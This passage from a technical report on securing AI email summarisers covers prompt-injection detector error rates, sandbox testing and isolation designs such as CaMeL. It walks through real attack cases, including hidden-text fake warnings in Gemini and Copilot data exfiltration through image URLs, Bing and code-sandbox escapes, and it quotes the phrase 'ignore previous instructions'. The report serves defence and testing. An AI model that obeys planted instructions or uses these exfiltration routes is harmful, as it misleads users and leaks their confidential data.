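A summariser without tools makes no calls, so MELON has nothing to compare and cannot raise an alarm at any threshold. In an assistant with tools, the normal run may include a call to fetch the emails, but the false sentence appears in the text of the answer, which MELON does not check.

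Comparing the text as well would not easily fix this. Zhu and colleagues left it out because the wording of the two runs can differ even when both carry out the same attack, which would hide the match. Summaries are also a problem because MELON treats an action as suspicious when it doesn't depend on the user's request, and even a good summary depends mostly on the document. Two uncompromised summaries of the supplier's thread will both mention the late delivery, whatever prompt produced them.

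*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* acknowledges a closely related gap. If a user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and a poisoned record gives the attacker's address as the doctor's, the agent calls the correct tool with the wrong recipient. The defence does not detect the attack because no unauthorised call takes place. The clerk faces the same problem, except that she makes the payment herself.

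Kang and colleagues' system, IntentGuard, does not depend on tool calls. It makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, which could include one to report a new account number. IntentGuard then searches the prompt for the origin of each instruction. If an instruction comes from untrusted text, the system either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage and runs the model again. Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on agents that use tools and browse the web, so its performance on summaries is unknown. Like known-answer detection and DataSentinel, it cannot be expected to catch forged content that contains no instruction.

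### Nine detectors on long email threads

Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors in LongPIBench. For the synthetic email task, they used 100 threads and a single type of payload, the false claim of authority. All four authors of LongPIBench had also worked on DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The error rates for email summaries, in per cent, were:

| Detector | False positives, synthetic threads | False negatives, synthetic threads | False positives, Enron emails | False negatives, Enron emails |
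|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43 | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| DataSentinel | 77 | 14 | 85 | 7 |
| Known-answer detection | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 1 | 98 | 0 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PIShield | 0 | 85 | 0 | 67 |
| DeBERTa classifier (Protect AI) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Embedding classifier | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

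A detector that flagged threads at random would flag clean and poisoned ones equally often, so a useful detector must flag poisoned threads more often than clean ones. Known-answer detection and the DistilBERT classifier flagged every synthetic thread, and the DeBERTa and embedding classifiers flagged none, so none of the four distinguished poisoned threads from clean ones. DataSentinel flagged 86 per cent of the poisoned threads and 77 per cent of the clean ones, but with 100 threads of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. Attention Tracker had the largest gap on synthetic threads, flagging 79 per cent of the poisoned ones and 43 per cent of the clean ones. On the Enron emails, it caught only half of the attacks, and PIShield, which uses a model's internal features, had a larger gap.

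PIShield is the most interesting of the nine for a product because it caught some attacks without flagging any clean threads. It did much better on code reviews, where it missed only 13 per cent of attacks, so email seems to be especially hard for it.

Some of the classifiers that flagged nothing may not have processed the payload at all. Small classifiers often accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, and software may discard the rest of a longer text without warning. An integrator can test for this by moving an obvious payload from the top of a long thread to the bottom and checking whether the detector's score changes.

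One remedy is to divide the thread into segments, scan each one separately and flag the whole thread if any segment looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues tested this in an appendix, and no detector reached a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms at any segment size. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks but greatly increased false alarms, and larger segments did the reverse.

Part of the reason is that the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments scanned, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent per email and independent errors, scanning the clerk's forty emails one by one would give a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^40) of at least one false alarm on a clean thread. Errors within a real thread are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but the false positive rate per segment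 still has to be far lower than the rate that is acceptable for the whole thread.

### Why the earlier tests looked better

The detectors earned their reputations with much better results than these. In the DataSentinel paper, Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven tasks with 100 clean texts each, and it wrongly flagged one of the 700 texts. It missed at most 7 per cent of non-adaptive attacks in any setting. In the summarisation task, known-answer detection wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean texts, compared with 100 per cent of the email threads in LongPIBench. Zhong and colleagues found that Attention Tracker wrongly flagged 14 per cent of clean texts and missed 20 per cent of attacks. On LongPIBench's synthetic threads, its false positive rate was three times as high, but its false negative rate was almost the same.

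Document length is the most likely explanation for the extra false alarms. The payload's wording cannot be responsible, since clean threads contain no payload. Requests in ordinary correspondence could be, as the DataSentinel paper warns that harmless instructions may trigger the alarm. But DataSentinel also flagged all 100 of LongPIBench's clean research papers, which contain few requests to the reader. The 500 texts used to fine-tune it were short, so it may not have learned to repeat the string in front of tens of pages. Liu and colleagues suggest that length could weaken defences either by diluting the signal in a much larger input or by putting distance between the trusted instruction and the payload, which changes their relative influence. They do not determine which explanation is correct.

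The payload's wording could explain some of the missed attacks. Most payloads in the DataSentinel tests were instructions to switch to a different task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and many included a phrase like "ignore previous instructions". The claim of authority in LongPIBench resembles a message that might well appear in a company's email. Prompt Guard missed none of the optimised attacks reported in the DataSentinel paper and 98 per cent of those in LongPIBench's synthetic email threads. However, both input length and payload wording differed between the two studies, so separating their effects would require testing the DataSentinel payloads in long threads and the claim of authority in short emails.

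A detector's error rates depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Prompt Guard classifies text as benign, injection or jailbreak. In the DataSentinel paper, Liu and colleagues counted either of the last two as an alarm, and Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 98 per cent of the clean texts for summarisation, against 1 per cent of the synthetic threads in LongPIBench. A different rule for turning its output into an alarm could account for part of the difference. A single pair of error rates describes a detector at one setting and gives little indication of what it could achieve at another. Microsoft's email competition avoided this problem by capping every detector's false positive rate in advance.

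The false-alarm rate of Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier can depend heavily on the documents. It flagged no clean threads in LongPIBench. In the AgentDojo tests of *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, however, adding the classifier when there was no attack reduced the share of tasks that gpt-oss-120b completed from 62 to 39 per cent. False alarms are the obvious explanation, because those runs contained no injected instructions.

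These figures all come from attacks that the researchers did not adapt to the detector. Adaptive attackers have also evaded trial-run detectors, including DataSentinel in one of its own tests. This is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found for published defences in general.

### One million emails

Error rates that look tolerable in a test can be hopeless in a product, because nearly all real emails are clean. Suppose a service summarises a million emails, of which 100 contain a payload. The number 100 is an assumption chosen for the example. With Attention Tracker's rates on the synthetic threads:

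Poisoned emails caught = 100 × (1 − 0.21) = 79

Clean emails wrongly flagged = 999,900 × 0.43 ≈ 430,000

Only about one alarm in 5,400 would be real. In general, if π is the share of emails with a payload, then:

Share of alarms that are real = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Even if one email in a hundred contained a payload, a hundred times more than in the example, fewer than 2 per cent of Attention Tracker's alarms would be real.

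The service has no good way to respond to 430,000 false alarms. If it withholds the summaries, it loses almost half of its output. If it adds warnings, users will see so many that they stop reading them. Liu and colleagues write that an application may eventually stop using a detector that raises many false alarms.

A detector that caught 79 of the 100 poisoned emails would need a false positive rate below 79/999,900, or about 0.008 per cent, to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones. None of the tests described here is large enough to demonstrate such a low rate. By the rule of 3/N, an integrator would need to test about 38,000 clean emails without a false alarm. PIShield raised no false alarms in 100 synthetic threads, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. At that upper limit, it would raise 30,000 false alarms in a million emails while catching about 15 attacks.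 If DataSentinel's true rate matches its one error in 700 short texts, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms in a million emails.

The same detector can be useful before release, when poisoned documents are common and people can check the results. On LongPIBench's 100 clean and 100 poisoned threads, Attention Tracker raised 122 alarms, of which 79, or 65 per cent, were correct. Its error rates are the same as in the million emails, and only the share of poisoned documents has changed. An integrator who has collected 500 outside threads as clean examples for a test suite could use it to look for payloads already in them. It would flag roughly 215 clean threads, which a few people could read in a day or two, or run through a test sandbox with fake accounts.

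A pre-release test should report the false positive rate on a large sample of the product's ordinary traffic, separately from the results on the adversarial suite. The integrator can multiply that rate by the number of documents it expects to summarise in a day to estimate the number of daily false alarms, and then decide whether anyone could handle that many.

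## What a sandbox reveals and what isolation prevents

An integrator can run the whole pipeline on a document in a test sandbox and record what happens, rather than scanning the document or making one trial call. This takes longer than a scan, but the results are easier to interpret. For example, if a fake order number from the mailbox appears in a request to an unknown server, the integrator can see that data has leaked without having to set a detection threshold.

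### A sandbox for the clerk's email

The sandbox needs the same converter, standing instructions, model version and settings as the product. Its mailbox is fake and contains the supplier's forty emails, along with messages an attacker would want to steal, such as an order confirmation and a password reset. Each of these messages contains a different canary, so a leaked canary shows which message it came from.

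If the summariser belongs to an assistant with tools, the integrator replaces each tool with a stub, which records the call and returns a believable answer without touching a real system. The stubs' answers have to reflect the assistant's earlier actions, because an attack may take several steps and stop when one seems to fail. If the assistant sends an email, for example, a copy should appear in the fake outbox.

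The benchmark suite in *AgentDojo* (2024) is a well-known public example of such a simulated environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how it works. An agent reads and changes the state of a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and the payloads fill marked places inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. After the run, a short program checks the final state, for example whether an email has been sent or money has moved, so no model has to judge the result.

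All outgoing traffic should go to a recording server that the integrator controls. A firewall that only drops each connection often logs just the domain name, while the stolen data is usually in the rest of the address. Nguyen and colleagues take similar precautions in their suite for command-line agents. They start every run in a fresh container (an isolated environment) with read-only system files and restricted network access, and they redirect the addresses to which payloads try to send stolen data.

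The sandbox also has to display the summary in the real email client, because data leaks through an image address only when the client loads the image. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used this route. After each document, the integrator deletes the whole environment, including the assistant's memory and any cached files, and starts again from a saved copy. Otherwise, a note planted by one document could affect the summary of the next.

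In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Integrators therefore have to test the isolation itself. A script inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside server, send a real email and open the production database, and all three attempts should fail.

### One poisoned email in the logs

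Suppose the hidden sentence in the supplier's thread now includes, besides the false account number, instructions for the assistant to find the latest order in the mailbox, show a logo whose URL contains the order number, and save that account number in its notes.

The sandbox delivers the message to its own mail server, and the converter extracts the text. The log of the full prompt shows the white sentence in ordinary type below the signature, so the payload has reached the model. The model then searches the mailbox for "order", and the stub returns the fake confirmation. Next, the model calls the memory tool with a note about the supplier's new account. The finished summary looks normal, with a line each on the delivery and the dispute, the new account among the action points and a small logo. When the email client displays the summary, it requests the logo from the recording server, using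 an address that contains the order number.

Most of these signs could also have an innocent cause:

| Sign | What the sandbox records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing request | The client asks an unknown server for an image and includes the fake order number | Nothing, since the number exists only in the fake mailbox |
| Tool call | The assistant searches for orders | It wants background on the disputed invoice |
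| Memory write | A note gives the false account | It routinely saves facts about suppliers |
| Canary in the output | The false account is among the action points | The summary quotes the number as a warning |
| Difference from the clean version | The supplier's warning about bank details is missing | Summaries vary from run to run |

The integrator therefore needs clean runs for comparison here too, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise run each task with and without an attack.

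Their results show how much a check for specific events can miss. They scored each run with a model judge, which read the whole record, and with a program that looked for concrete traces such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. The judge marked 8,573 runs as compromised, and the program found no trace in 3,367 (39 per cent) of them. After inspecting 50 disagreements by hand, they concluded that the agent had usually adopted the attacker's goal or started on it without producing the expected trace. In another 1,022 runs, only the program raised an alarm, typically because the agent had used a tool it would have used anyway.

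An email's body is only one entry point for malicious instructions. Nguyen and colleagues plant payloads in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, and their software labels everything the agent reads as one of twelve types. Some of these texts, such as error messages, exist only once the agent is running. For an email summariser, equivalents include an attachment's name, a document inside a zip file, or a converter's error message that quotes the text it could not read. The payload's position within each text varies less. Of the 56 attacks, 50 add it at the end and none puts it in the middle, where the clerk's quoted history would be.

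### What a quiet log leaves open

A payload can also take effect after the summary is written. Suppose the hidden sentence tells the assistant to give a false account only when the clerk wants to pay. Her summary is accurate, no tool runs, and the sandbox records nothing unusual. An hour later she asks the assistant which account to use for the invoice, and it gives her the false one because the payload is still in the conversation.

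*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models agents mathematically. One function determines which outside texts an agent treats as instructions, and another determines when it obeys them, which can be at any later step of the session. A sandbox run that ends with the summary covers only the first few steps.

The integrator can extend the run by asking the questions a clerk would probably ask next, then opening a new session without clearing the assistant's memory. The integrator therefore has to reset the memory between documents, not between sessions about the same document, because that would erase the note that carries the attack. Payloads that act only under certain conditions are harder to catch. One might apply only after a certain date, or only if the recipient's address belongs to the furniture maker, in which case a fake mailbox under another name would never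 trigger it. No finite script of questions and settings can exclude every such condition.

Differences between the sandbox and the product can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their own test software and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same model, task and payload. Only 102, or 22 per cent, succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, since they selected attacks that had already worked once and a model's behaviour varies between runs. Even so, the software around the model evidently matters a great deal. An integrator who tests the right model with a simplified converter or prompt could find attacks that fail in the product, or miss attacks that work there.

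The remaining gap matters most for summaries. A payload that only inserts the false account number into the summary causes no event for the sandbox to log, and trial runs that watch for tool calls miss it too. The canary check still works in a test suite, because the integrator wrote the payload and knows which number to look for. When the integrator uses the sandbox to examine a suspicious email from outside, they don't know which number to look for, and the log shows only that the summariser read an email and wrote a summary.

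### Taking tools and secrets away from the model that reads

Malicious instructions that testing missed will still be subject to the limits built into the released product. The simplest form of runtime isolation is to give the model that reads untrusted text no tools and no data beyond the document.

Dongol uses a small example to show why this works. Alice's assistant, which can fetch web pages, looks up her private account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. In the email, an attacker instructs the assistant to fetch a page on the attacker's site with Alice's account number in the address. If the model obeys, the number leaks. In the repaired version, a monitor outside the model withdraws the web tool as soon as the assistant reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor blocks it.

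Dongol uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a general result about leaks. Suppose that, before the first untrusted text arrives, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. An injection then cannot expose any secret that would be kept by an imaginary assistant that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. This holds whatever the payload's wording and however long the model delays before obeying, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies. The proof also assumes that each injection triggers a single call.

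The assistant must give up its ability to send messages before it reads the email. If it reads the email, looks up a secret and only then gives up that ability, an injected instruction can make it send the secret first. Giving up the ability after reading the email but before looking up the secret is still too late, because the assistant may already hold other private data from earlier work.

The guarantee also depends on the product around the model. Dongol requires that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see, such as loading an image, and that each new session starts with nothing retained from untrusted text. An assistant that carries notes between sessions violates the second condition, so delayed payloads remain a problem even when its tools are locked.

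### Two models and a plan

An assistant that summarises emails and also sends them cannot simply do without tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which has the tools and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. When the clerk asks for her summary:

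1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the thread. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1, and the privileged model sees only that name.
3. The privileged model orders a summary of $VAR1.
4. The quarantined model reads the thread, including the hidden sentence, and writes the summary. The controller stores this as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2 to the clerk.

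The hidden sentence cannot make the assistant forward the thread, because the model that reads it cannot send anything. Willison adds that links and images in the output may point only to approved addresses. He also describes a remaining attack, in which an attacker uses the summary to persuade the user to copy encoded private data into a website. He called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use.

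It also has a flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers identified when they designed a successor, CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so a payload in the notes can replace it. The privileged model then sends the right document to the wrong person without reading the payload.

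In CaMeL, the privileged model first writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the program might be:

```
thread = get_thread("timber supplier")
account = quarantined_llm("Find the supplier's account number", thread)
pay(account, 4200)
```

The payload cannot add a line to the program, because the program is complete before any model reads the thread. This separates control (which steps the assistant takes) from the data it handles. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it, then checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. Here the account number comes from an email, so a policy that allows payments only to accounts in the firm's supplier records would block the payment or make the assistant ask the clerk first.

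Checking each call this way goes further than blocking network access. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the model send sensitive data in a plausible email. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and a clerk who must approve every payment may soon approve them all without looking. Willison reports that CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems.

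### What the isolation costs

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and several studies report what it costs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, because they could not fully reproduce them. *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which each present a competing defence, ran CaMeL themselves. The figures are percentages, and "clean tasks" are those without an attack:

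| Source of the CaMeL figures | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results, quoted by Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 57.7 | 0 | 83.0 | 53.6 |
| *Kairos* | 28.3 | 0.4 | 87.0 | 40.4 |
| *SecureClaw* | – | 0 | – | 29.9 |

Some of this security comes from agents that did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and reports 5,581 runs in which both the attack and the user's task failed. Of these, 4,706 had at most two tool calls. The model often did not produce a program that CaMeL could execute, and an agent that stops early cannot carry out an attack.

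Inactivity does not explain everything, though. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies off and then on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded without the policies, so the agents were active enough to be hijacked. With the policies on, every attack failed, but task completion fell sharply. Separating the system into two models evidently did little against these attacks until the policies also checked the data.

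Some of the lost tasks fail because tool descriptions are incomplete. The privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions lack these format details and added them. It describes the extra work as modest because developers have to do it only once.

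Newer designs may interfere less with an agent's normal tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps freely but checks where each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. On AgentDyn, another suite for agents, ROPE reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, and the share of clean tasks completed from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent. These figures come from ROPE's own developers.

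A firm that sells only summaries can avoid most of these drawbacks. The tasks that CaMeL fails need tools, and Dongol's repaired summariser works just as well after the monitor withdraws the web tool, because summarising an email doesn't require it.

### Why the false account number still gets through

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind all these designs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that achieve this to some degree. Two are the two-model pattern and writing a program in advance, as in CaMeL. The other four are letting the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, fixing the sequence of tool calls beforehand, having a separate model read each document, and deleting the user's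 request before the model processes the results.

In the clerk's case, these limits stop the hidden sentence from causing a payment or sending the thread to a stranger, but not from changing the summary. The quarantined model, whose job is to write free text about the thread, is as vulnerable to the hidden sentence as any other model, and its summary, $VAR2, contains the false account number. The controller displays $VAR2 because the clerk asked for it. In CaMeL, the tags would show that the text came from the supplier's thread and that the clerk may read it, so displaying it breaks no rule.

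Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise this in their example of an email assistant. With a fixed plan, an injection cannot add an email but can rewrite the one the user requested. With two models, a draft reply can still carry instructions to the user's colleagues, or private data encoded in invisible characters.

One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation was similar. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the attacker's text appeared in the answer. Other systems that track data flow failed on the same case, which *The LLMbda Calculus* interprets as a limit of the whole approach. Ma and colleagues state that their defence does not aim to stop attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply.

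The false number can even get past checks on payments. ROPE would reject an account number that appears only in a stranger's email, but it accepts values in the user's own request, on the assumption that the attacker cannot alter what the user types. If the clerk reads the false number in her summary and asks the assistant to pay that account, the number becomes part of her request, and a check on its origin would accept it.

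Restricting the form of the output helps. In a system that summarises product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a separate model read each review and report only on fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A malicious review can still get its own product credited with every good quality, but so could an ordinary fake review, and it can't affect how the system reads the other reviews.

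If this design were applied to the clerk's thread, a separate model would read each email and fill in a few fields, including whether the message mentions bank details. The hidden sentence in the last email could not suppress the supplier's warning in an early one, because the model reading the early email would never see the hidden sentence. This protection would disappear if the models wrote free-text summaries for another model to combine. The clerk would lose whatever the fields leave out, such as the supplier's tone or an unexpected request. The attacker would still control the fields for their own email, so a field for the supplier's account number would contain the false number.

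## Failures found in released products

Security researchers have made released products write false text into summaries and leak private data. Isolation is meant to stop the leaks but does little to prevent the false text. Each case report shows that an attack worked on some version of a product, but few include the number of failed attempts, so they cannot show how common the weakness is. The reports do show where each pipeline failed, and therefore which test could have exposed the fault before release, although the right test is much easier to identify afterwards.

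### False warnings in email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on Gemini, Google's model, in the Workspace version of Gmail. The attack used an email containing an instruction in white text of zero size. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning at the end that their Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The warning looked as if it came from Google. The email needed no link or attachment, which many mail filters look for.

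0DIN, a bug bounty programme founded by Mozilla, published *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* on 10 July 2025 and rated the flaw medium severity. The researcher had disclosed it on 4 February. In 0DIN's record, the victim asks for a summary of all unread emails. This is worse than summarising a single message because the attacker's email can affect the result without the victim opening or choosing it.

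TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) reports Google's reply that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack. Figueroa writes that the technique still worked in July 2025, although researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and Google had published mitigations.

The extractor failed by passing on text that the recipient could not see, and the model failed by following the instruction in it. Figueroa thinks that a fake administrator tag around the instruction gave it extra authority. This is plausible, since false claims of authority were also effective in LongPIBench, but he reports no run without the tag. A small fixed suite could have caught the fault with one email containing hidden text and a forged claim of authority, and a script that searches the summary for the phone number.

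In March 2026, eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* reported on research by the security firm Permiso showing that text in an email could alter Microsoft Copilot's summary and so deliver a phishing message in the assistant's voice. The researchers tried the attack in Outlook's summary button, Outlook's Copilot pane and Copilot in Teams. Mynavi News' *Copilotに フィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports that Teams was the most easily affected, and that Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the instruction. In one successful example, Copilot went on to search internal information as the email instructed.

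The difference between Outlook and Teams matters for testing because an integrator that offers summaries in three places has three pipelines, even if they share a model and a brand name. A test suite run only on the summary button would have made Teams look safer than it was.

### A laboratory test that resembles a product failure

A much-discussed demonstration from August 2026, described in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, used an Outlook add-in that Forcepoint built for the purpose, not a released product. The add-in joined the email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a two-sentence instruction to summarise. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system.

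The test email had 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The hidden text gave a false invoice amount and date, and told the model not to mention the notice. Gibney fixed the success criteria in advance and ran the clean and poisoned versions ten times each:

| What the summary contained | Clean email | Poisoned email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
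| Name of the real contact | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows are the most useful part of the experiment because they record an omission alongside a clean baseline, which none of the product reports does. The poisoned summary left out the true details, so a reader would not have seen two conflicting amounts and become suspicious.

Gibney's attack succeeded in all ten runs, but this is little evidence of how often such an attack works elsewhere. He used one email and one model and set the temperature to zero, so the runs are close to ten copies of one observation. ReversingLabs attributes to him the claim that the attack "succeeds reliably in production conditions", but his post doesn't support this, since it describes an isolated laboratory system without any of the recommended safeguards.

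Forcepoint also ran its September follow-up as its own test, in which a forged email thread altered a summary without containing any commands. Ahmed reports that the researchers used six emails and placed the forged content in plain view, below 30 blank lines or in hidden text. An integrator can copy the designs of both Forcepoint tests into a test suite, but neither test is evidence that Outlook or another named product has the fault.

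### Apple's model and the apps that use it

Apple lets app developers use the small language model that runs on its devices. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, could make this model produce output of an attacker's choosing. They combined two known techniques to get past the model's training and the filters that they believe Apple applies to its input and output. In the published example, the model insulted the user.

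The attack worked 76 per cent of the time on 100 random prompts. If these trials were independent, a Wilson interval would put the true rate between 67 and 83 per cent. RSAC tested the model directly, not a summary feature, so the figure does not measure how often an attacker could falsify an Apple summary. But any app that used this model to summarise outside text would have had the same weakness.

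RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC had seen no use of the attack outside its own research.

A developer who builds a summariser on Apple's model, which many apps share, cannot inspect the model's weights, retrain it or change Apple's filters, so the developer has to wait for Apple to release a fix and for users to install it. One update protects every app, but until it arrives, one working attack may be usable against all of them. The damage would depend on the app. RSAC mentions fitness records and family videos as data that an attacker might reach, though its published example shows only the insult.

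RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people already used apps capable of exposing the weakness. It derived this figure from App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5 and 5 per cent of customers write one, which alone produces a tenfold range. The estimate may also be too high for attacks by strangers, because it includes apps that use the model whether or not they give it text from outside. For example, a fitness app that reads only its owner's workouts gives an outsider no text in which to hide instructions.

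A fixed suite of ordinary commands would probably have missed this fault. To find it, Apple would have needed to run adaptive attacks against the model with its filters on, including attacks designed to get past both at once. App developers could have run their own suite through the finished app, but a pass would have shown only that the app resisted the payloads they tried.

### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

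EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, presents it as a failure to keep a model within its intended scope, and reports several versions of the attack to Microsoft. An outsider's email could make Copilot leak information from its context, the material it had gathered to answer the user. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click on anything, but Copilot still had to process the email, for example while answering an ordinary request.

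According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, the data leaked from Copilot through an image URL, so following the malicious instructions and displaying the model's answer both contributed to the leak.

The security firm Aim found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, then published the details on 11 June after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and said that attackers had not accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

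A test sandbox like the one for the clerk's email, with its canaries and recording server, could have exposed EchoLeak, but it would not have been enough for the attacks that came next. In December 2026, much the same team, now at Cato Networks, published three more ways to get data out of Copilot under the name *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, and Copilot rejected a direct command but obeyed the same demand when the email presented it as a routine business requirement for completing the user's task. Copilot would have scored well on a suite containing only direct commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers found the weakness with AI agents that wrote malicious prompts and tested them. These outside researchers were applying the adaptive loop to a released product.

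The researchers then needed a way to send the data out. Microsoft limits the addresses from which a browser may load images while showing Copilot's answers. In the first ReLeak attack, the browser sent the image request only to Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, which Microsoft trusts. Bing then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the confidential text.

In the second attack, Copilot created a document containing a link with the secret in its address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where a background service followed the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the conversation had ended.

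A sandbox would miss both attacks if it left out what happens after Copilot responds. If the testers replace Bing and OneDrive with stubs, nothing contacts the attacker's server, and if they delete the environment as soon as the summary appears, the background service never opens the file. The test has to include the real services that handle Copilot's output, or faithful copies, and keep recording for some time after the summary appears.

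Cato's researchers reported the ReLeak flaws, including a third that involved running code, between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The last repair came at least twelve weeks after the report. Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers complain of "too little progress" since EchoLeak, but their findings support a narrower criticism, that blocking one destination did little to stop the model from looking for confidential text and trying to send it.

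### When the code sandbox leaks

Copilot can also write and run code in an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network access. In the third ReLeak attack, the researchers got around the restrictions and had Copilot's Python code send confidential information directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the vulnerability 8.6 out of 10 for severity and patched it on 17 September.

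A few months earlier, the data security firm Rubrik had also escaped from this kind of environment, using an attack called ChatMate. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes the attack, which arrived in an ordinary-looking document that the victim uploaded to Copilot. The victim saw a harmless answer about the document, while the attacker gained a two-way connection to the victim's Copilot and could ask it, for instance, to copy out every document containing a password.

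The code environment had no internet access, as intended, but its host machine did. A flaw in the software separating the two let the attacker's code cross into the host. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it in April and paid a $48,000 bounty.

These are failures of runtime isolation, and they call for different tests. A script that tries to contact an outside server might have found the ReLeak fault, depending on how much effort the bypass took. It would not have found ChatMate, because the network block worked and the weakness was in the layer beneath it. To find that weakness, an integrator needs a conventional penetration test, in which specialists run hostile code and try to break out. Testing with poisoned documents can't replace this, because the language model only had to deliver the code.

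TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a flaw in Manus, an agent that users can connect to Gmail. Manus recognised a plainly worded malicious email and warned the user. But when researchers from Salt Labs disguised a simple piece of code in an unusual encoding, Manus decoded it and ran it on the server before warning the user. The developers patched the flaw. The code was harmless, so the test showed that an email could run code, but not what an attacker could have stolen.

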